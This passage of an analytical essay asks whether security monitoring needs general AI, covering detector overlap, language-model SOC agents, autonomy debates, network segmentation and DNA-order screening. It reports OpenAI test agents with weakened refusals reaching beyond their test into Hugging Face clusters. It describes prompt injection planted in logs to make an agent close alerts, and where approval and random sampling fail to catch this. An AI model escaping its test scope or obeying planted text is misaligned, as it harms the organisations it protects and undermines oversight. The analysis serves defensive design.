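Adding a second network device therefore removed most of the misses, though fewer than if the devices had failed independently. The shortfall was greatest for the attacks that were hardest to detect. In the 2013 firewall test, a model that assumed independence predicted that no exploit would get past more than three of the nine devices, but eight exploits got past all nine. Frei attributes the overlap to vendors relying on the same sources of threat information. The endpoint tests used only 43 exploits, so their percentages are rough.

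Boggs, Du and Stolfo, in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, found less overlap. They had deliberately vulnerable computers follow links from real spam and recorded what happened when a website infected one. For each attack they kept the email, web address, network traffic and malicious file together, so they could test more than 40 products that read different kinds of data. They grouped the attacks into 36 clusters of similar emails and counted a cluster as detected only if a product caught every attack in it.

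On average, the products overlapped only slightly more than they would have by chance. The best antivirus program detected 29 of the 36 clusters, and the best web address checker detected 22. If their misses had been independent, they would have had 2.7 misses in common, and they had three. A spam filter detected all three, as well as 28 other clusters.

Differences in what the products examined may explain part of the contrast. Frei's pairs consisted of two network devices or two endpoint products, while the antivirus program, address checker and spam filter each examined a different part of the attack. But most of the products Boggs and colleagues tested were antivirus engines reading the same files, and even these did not all fail together. One explanation the researchers suggest is that vendors shared too little information about attacks. This conflicts somewhat with Frei's view that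 the vendors used the same sources, though both could be partly right, since a new threat may reach some vendors days before others. The average product detected 11.3 clusters on the first scan and 27.3 after weeks of repeated scans.

Neither experiment can show how today's products overlap. Columbia University IDS Lab's *Security Metrics* dates the spam data to spring 2012 and warns users about its age. The spam attacks were also crude and widespread, and Boggs and colleagues did not measure false alarms, which would increase with each added product. A buyer can still use the method to record which attacks each product misses and choose the next product to cover them. In this sample, three products were enough to detect all 36 clusters, which supports buying a few tools that examine different things rather than 83 tools.

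The best argument for separate tools is that they let someone other than the main supplier notice its mistakes. The State Department caught a Microsoft failure in 2023 with a rule that relied on Microsoft's own log, so the check doesn't have to be completely independent. Many organisations could do the same by storing their records together and keeping a few detectors from different makers. If the central store fails, analysts lose the combined view, but each detector can still raise its own alerts.

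### An AI with access to every tool

A language-model agent that reads from every tool could give a company much of the convenience of a single platform without replacing the tools. But it would also bring back the platform's weakness, because every investigation would depend on the same model. Copies of one model are poor checks on each other. Tsegai and colleagues compared five GPT-4.1 approaches, and all five missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their mistakes had been independent, the number would have been about nine. Some of those alerts may have been difficult for any investigator, but alerts like these also lead different products to share a weakness.

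An intruder can also try to mislead the agent through prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model may treat as an instruction. Logs contain text that outsiders choose, such as email subjects and file names, and the model receives this text along with its instructions. A SIEM rule that only compares account names is not vulnerable, because it doesn't interpret sentences. Adding a second model as a reviewer, as AIDA does, may not help if that model reads the same planted text.

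Limiting what an agent can do reduces the damage if it is misled. An agent with read-only access, like the Companion at the university, can write a bad report, but it can't delete logs or create an administrator account. An agent that can change every tool would be as dangerous if an intruder controlled it as the credential that opened several of Hugging Face's clusters. Even a read-only agent can see a lot of confidential data, so a company should give it separate, limited access to each tool and stop it from sending data outside the company.

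If the agent needs to act, a person can approve the more serious steps. Suppose it proposes locking 20 accounts a day, and an analyst spends five minutes checking each proposal against the original records, not just the agent's summary. That takes less than two hours a day. The company could still let the agent lock a single ordinary account without waiting for approval, to stop a fast intruder.

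Approval does not help when the agent wrongly closes an alert, because there is no action to approve. An intruder may plant text in a log to cause this. Analysts could reread a random 1% of closed alerts, which at the research centre would mean about 130 a day and take up nearly two analysts' time. But if an intrusion set off ten alerts and the agent closed them all, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Random checks are better at revealing a repeated mistake than at catching one intruder. Alerts that are rarely false, such as those from decoy credentials, should therefore go straight to a person.

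Updates to the agent need the same caution as updates to a sensor. A new model or one changed sentence in its instructions can affect every investigation on the same day, and a failure may be harder to notice than a crashed computer because the agent will keep producing plausible reports. A SOC can test the new version on old incidents, including some with misleading text planted in the logs, and then on a small share of live alerts while the old version handles the rest. It can also keep the old version ready in case the results get worse.

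## The argument that joining the tools requires general AI

Giving one language-model agent access to every tool is a fairly modest way to join them. A more ambitious argument holds that the job needs general AI. It runs as follows:

1. Attackers cross domains.
2. Each narrow tool watches one domain, so it misses what lies between them.
3. Joining the tools' findings takes open-ended judgement, because nobody can list every combination of events in advance.
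4. Human analysts have that judgement, but they are too slow or too few.
5. So defence needs general AI.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that only general AI could exercise this judgement in place of people. The cases already described raise an objection to each premise.

| Premise | Objection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attackers cross domains | Designers can close many of the crossings | One credential opened several of Hugging Face's clusters |
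| 2. Narrow tools miss what lies between | Sometimes the tools catch the intruder and nobody acts | Target's FireEye alerts |
| 3. Joining takes open-ended judgement | Much of it is matching names and times | OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations by comparing credentials |
| 4. People are too slow or too few | They need to judge only what software can't settle | The State Department's mail rule left its analysts a handful of alerts |
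| Unstated: only general AI can replace them | A much weaker model may be enough | GLM-5.2 helped to decode the stolen data at Hugging Face |

None of these examples completely refutes the argument, which requires only that some intrusions fit all its premises. The clerk's case fits the first two premises and may fit the others at a company with 100,000 accounts. Whether such cases require general AI depends on what "general AI" means.

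### Three meanings of general AI

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) divides artificial general intelligence (AGI) into autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent AI that combines high levels of all three. His division also helps distinguish three things that people call general AI.

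"General AI" can mean a general-purpose language model that an organisation uses for a single job, such as investigating alerts. Such a model has broad knowledge but little autonomy, and small models have already done well at this in tests. In this sense, it is plausible that closing some context gaps requires general AI, and a company can act on that conclusion today. However, general AI isn't required for gaps that a simple rule could close.

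General AI can also mean a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Aguirre defines "full" AGI more strictly, as matching top experts in essentially every mental task, and points out that no human meets this standard. If defence needs AI of this kind, organisations can't close the gaps until someone builds it. The best argument for this view is that interpreting an alert may require knowledge of almost anything, such as a new contract with a storage supplier or a minister's trip to Beijing. But an ordinary analyst who knows these facts can use them, and even a brilliant machine would need access to them.

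A narrow job can also draw on broad knowledge. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the example of translation, which improves with knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, although the task is only to turn one text into another. Aguirre, who favours narrower systems, concedes that a self-driving car has a nominally narrow task but needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably enough to be safe. Investigating alerts probably takes similarly broad knowledge, which supports premise 3 without implying that the investigator must be able to run a company or do original physics.

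The third meaning is an agent with broad freedom to act. This concerns permissions more than intelligence, since a company could give even a mediocre model administrator rights. The conclusion would then be that defenders must give software the authority to act. Only premise 4, that people are too slow, supports this conclusion. The need for judgement doesn't, because a system can give good advice without being able to carry it out.

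The argument is weaker than it looks if its evidence is about language models that do one job but its conclusion is about human-level AI or autonomous agents.

### Can narrow parts do a broad job?

Drexler, an engineer, wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It is about AI in general, but it bears directly on the unstated premise. He holds that broad abilities can come from combining many bounded "services" that each do a defined task. He counts coordination as one of these services, provided by components that direct others and gather their results.

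His main comparison is with human organisations. A company that runs a chemical plant employs chemists, accountants and engineers, and the managers who coordinate them need only a small part of each specialist's knowledge. He also cites a translation system in which one component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, these networks specialised in different aspects of language without being assigned them. If security works the same way, the software that joins alerts doesn't have to analyse email as well as the email filter does. In the clerk's case, it has to recognise that several records concern one account and put the events in order.

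A coordinator must also choose which service should handle a task. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services as lists of numbers and picking the service whose list is most similar. A common measure of similarity is

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + ...) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose the numbers stand for logins, cloud files and malware. The clerk's alert might be (0.8, 0.6, 0), a service that investigates cloud accounts (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a malware analyser (0, 0, 1). The alert has a similarity of 0.96 with the account service and 0 with the malware analyser, so it goes to the account service. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, which they learn from data.

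There is a gap wherever a task isn't close to what any existing service does. Drexler would fill it with a service that develops new services on demand, though he accepts that the first use will take time and data. In security, that delay may come just after an intruder has found the gap. Hugging Face could spend hours working out how the stolen data was encoded because it had already cut off the attackers.

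The comparison with a company is imperfect because chemists and accountants want the plant to run and will tell a manager about a problem. An intruder chooses steps that each detector rates as unimportant, so the coordinator may receive no alerts. Several steps in the clerk's case raised none. A coordinator that receives only alerts would miss those steps, and one that can search the raw records needs the right queries. This is a good reason to use a language model as the coordinator and keep the detectors narrow.

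Drexler writes that a complete set of services that could extend itself would be general artificial intelligence, but without a single agent in charge. He could therefore accept that defence needs general AI if the generality belonged to the whole system. Aguirre proposes a similar system in which no component comes close to AGI and people can follow how the parts work together. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, Drexler thought his abstract model fitted the facts quite well, although language models had developed very differently from anything he had expected.

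### How much freedom does the software need?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agent AIs will win out over tool AIs because agents act faster and learn more. He defines a tool AI as one that supplies information for people to act on, and an agent AI as one that acts for itself.

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process gains when one step gets faster:

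overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *q*) + *q*/*k*)

Here *q* is the share of the total time that the step takes, and *k* is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose an agent investigates an alert in 13 seconds, about as long as AIDA took, and a person then spends five minutes approving its proposal. The whole process takes 313 seconds. Making the agent infinitely fast would speed the process up by only 4%, while removing the person would make it 24 times faster. So the case for removing the person grows stronger as AI improves. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop this change, but expects the pressure to remove people to remain.

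Drexler's answer to this, which suits security well, is to separate fast tactical actions, such as steering a missile, from strategic choices, where quality matters more than speed. People can choose the strategy beforehand and let it include immediate responses. A SOC could decide in advance that software may isolate any machine that processes outsiders' datasets, but that only the head of operations may shut down the online shop. The software can then act within seconds on a decision that people had time to consider. This approach helps less in an emergency that the plan didn't foresee.

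Gwern also claims that agents draw better conclusions because they can choose what to examine next. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help. The tests of alert investigators suggest that this condition matters, since the ReAct agent often closed real alerts after searches that found nothing, while AIDA, which had instructions for that case, rarely did. But both agents chose only what to read, so the benefit of that freedom is no reason to let them delete files or lock accounts.

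Aguirre wants guarantees for systems that act, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Nobody can yet give such a probability for a language model's judgement, but a company can limit the consequences of a failure. If the login service accepts no more than one account lock an hour from the agent, the agent can lock at most 24 accounts a day, even if an intruder has misled it. The limit relies on ordinary access control, so it holds however the model behaves, as long as the agent can't change the limit.

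Others doubt that a capable AI will stay a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven and more like an agent. It adds that developers are building agents deliberately because customers want them. Aguirre partly agrees, writing that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous.

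The Hugging Face intrusion supports the doubters, because OpenAI had intended its agents to stay inside a test. Those agents had a hacking task and weakened refusals, so a model that summarises alerts is much less worrying. Still, calling that model a tool doesn't limit what it can do, and a SOC should set the limits in systems outside the model.

Aguirre also argues that humanity can wait for AGI, because most of its benefits will still be available once someone can build it safely. This is harder to accept in security, because attackers may not wait. His proposed limits on computing power would apply to attackers' models too, but he admits that people can probably remove the safeguards from powerful models released for general use. In a later Future of Life Institute podcast, *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements*, he proposes combining purpose-built tools with limits on access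 and legal liability for harm.

### Will SOCs still need people?

According to a summary quoted in Riedel Networks' *Predict 2025*, Gartner's report "There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC" says humans "will always contribute critical skills to the SOC" and advises using AI to support staff without fully replacing them.

Forrester's *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream* reaches the same conclusion by comparing security with chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but chess has fixed rules that both players accept, while attackers break rules. Forrester infers that software will always be vulnerable because it can't operate beyond the constraints people give it. This argument is somewhat weaker now that a model has helped responders work out an encoding the attackers improvised.

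Gwern draws the opposite lesson from chess. In contests between teams that combined people and programs, the people at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of mistakes by their human members. The same could happen in the parts of a SOC's work that most resemble chess, such as closing alerts about scheduled scans, where the right answer is clear and software can learn from many examples. Marks and Spencer's decision to shut down its own systems was different because managers had to weigh lost sales against an unknown threat and answer for the result.

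Anton Chuvakin, a former Gartner analyst, calls believers in a SOC without any people "delusional" in *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots*, which he describes as a rant. He was more measured with Cybersecurity Dive, saying it is plausible but risky for AI to respond to intrusions or patch old systems by itself. He would "flat-out refuse" to believe that AI could do some other tasks in the near or medium term.

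MSP Channel's *AI and the Rise of the Autonomous SOC* expects the autonomous SOC to become an established form of defence after a period of disappointment, but warns that costs rise with the number of alerts. Gartner (2025) also forecasts an "Autonomous Cyber Immune System", and the Gartner press release on the subject says organisations will need countermeasures that act "preemptively and independently of humans". Dennis Xu, a Gartner analyst, told Cybersecurity Dive that employees will probably never keep up with the number of agents and that other agents will eventually have to monitor those agents. If both sets of agents use the same model, though, they may share its mistakes.

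These forecasts conflict less than their titles suggest, because "autonomous" may mean that nobody works in the SOC or only that nobody reads routine alerts. Strike48's *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC* quotes another Gartner forecast, that security operations teams will have 50% more engineers than analysts by 2028, or 12 engineers and eight analysts in a team of 20. Junior analysts would move from triaging alerts to checking cases that AI has already handled. People would still be in charge, but most alerts might never reach them.

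All of this is opinion from firms that sell advice or products, and none of it measures how well a SOC works with fewer people. Shoard (2026), in *安全运营中心如何以安全的方式加快实现AI增强*, a Chinese-language summary of Gartner research, warns that automation may cause staff to lose their skills, which bears on premise 4. Senior analysts usually learn by triaging alerts, so a company that automates all its triage may have fewer people able to tell when the software is wrong. The shortage of analysts that justified the automation would then get worse.

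### Removing the crossings

Defenders can design systems to prevent much of the attacker's movement between domains, which Premise 1 treats as unavoidable. In a separated network, computers in one part can reach another part only through a controlled gateway. Short-lived credentials stop working after minutes or hours, which leaves a thief little time to use them. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program has only the access their work requires.

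Suppose a company has 20 systems and an intruder on any one of them can move directly to any other. That gives 20 × 19, or 380, routes. If the company divides the systems into four groups of five and allows one route in each direction between each pair of groups, 80 routes remain within the groups and 12 between them. Detectors on those 12 routes can monitor all movement between groups. An attempt to use a closed route is also suspicious, because no legitimate work depends on that route. The alert may still come from a badly configured program, but an analyst doesn't have to combine it with four others to see that something is wrong.

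In the clerk's case, the intruder opened the finance folder more than two hours after signing in. If her login had expired after an hour, the intruder would have needed a new one-time code to open it. Under least privilege, her account might have had access to only the 20 files she was working on instead of 300.

Short-lived credentials also make alerts easier to join. If a stolen credential works for only a day, every step that uses it happens within that day. A SIEM rule can then use a short time window, which links fewer alerts from harmless activity by chance.

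This approach removes part of the problem in premise 1 and reduces the workload in premise 4. It fails where the work requires systems to be connected. A shop's website has to know what is in stock and whether a payment has gone through, and the clerk has to read email from strangers and open finance files. An intruder who signs in as her can do whatever her job requires, and a quick one could copy the files within the hour. Making employees sign in eight times a day may also make them less likely to notice a false login page, because they get used to typing codes.

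Barriers can also fail without anyone noticing, as they did between Target's systems and between Microsoft's consumer and business accounts. Old systems add to the difficulty, as Marks and Spencer found. Some services, such as the login system, the help desk that resets passwords and the channel that delivers software updates, have to reach everything. An intruder who controls one of these can still cross the boundaries, so defenders have to concentrate their detectors and analysts there.

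### A test outside computing: gene-synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. Many compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. But each company sees only its own orders, so it can't tell when an order is worrying only in combination with one placed elsewhere. This is a context gap, and premises 1 and 2 both have close counterparts here.

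General AI at one of the companies wouldn't close the gap, however intelligent it was, because a competitor holds the missing record. The companies would have to share some information from their records. They could send details of certain orders to a trusted body that compares them, or keep the records themselves and answer limited queries from one another. Special-purpose software could do the comparison, since biologists can specify what it should look for.

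Deciding what a match means is harder, because nearly all customers are legitimate. If one order in a million were malicious and the pooled system wrongly flagged one innocent order in a thousand, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each malicious order. Someone would then have to judge whether each flagged laboratory had a good reason for its order, which is the kind of open-ended judgement that premise 3 describes. A language model might help by summarising the customer's published research. But making and shipping DNA usually takes days, so an expert has time to telephone the laboratory, and premise 4 is much weaker here than for an intrusion that spreads within hours.

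The main obstacles are policy problems. Orders can reveal unpublished research and commercial plans, so companies have good reason to keep them from competitors, and a central store of orders would need strong protection. A company that joins voluntarily also bears costs and delays that its rivals avoid. Governments could require every supplier to take part, or allow publicly funded laboratories to buy only from those that do. They would also have to agree on how to handle orders that cross borders, who may see the pooled records, and for how long. Someone also needs the authority to hold a suspicious order while experts investigate, or the warning could be ignored, as it was at Target.
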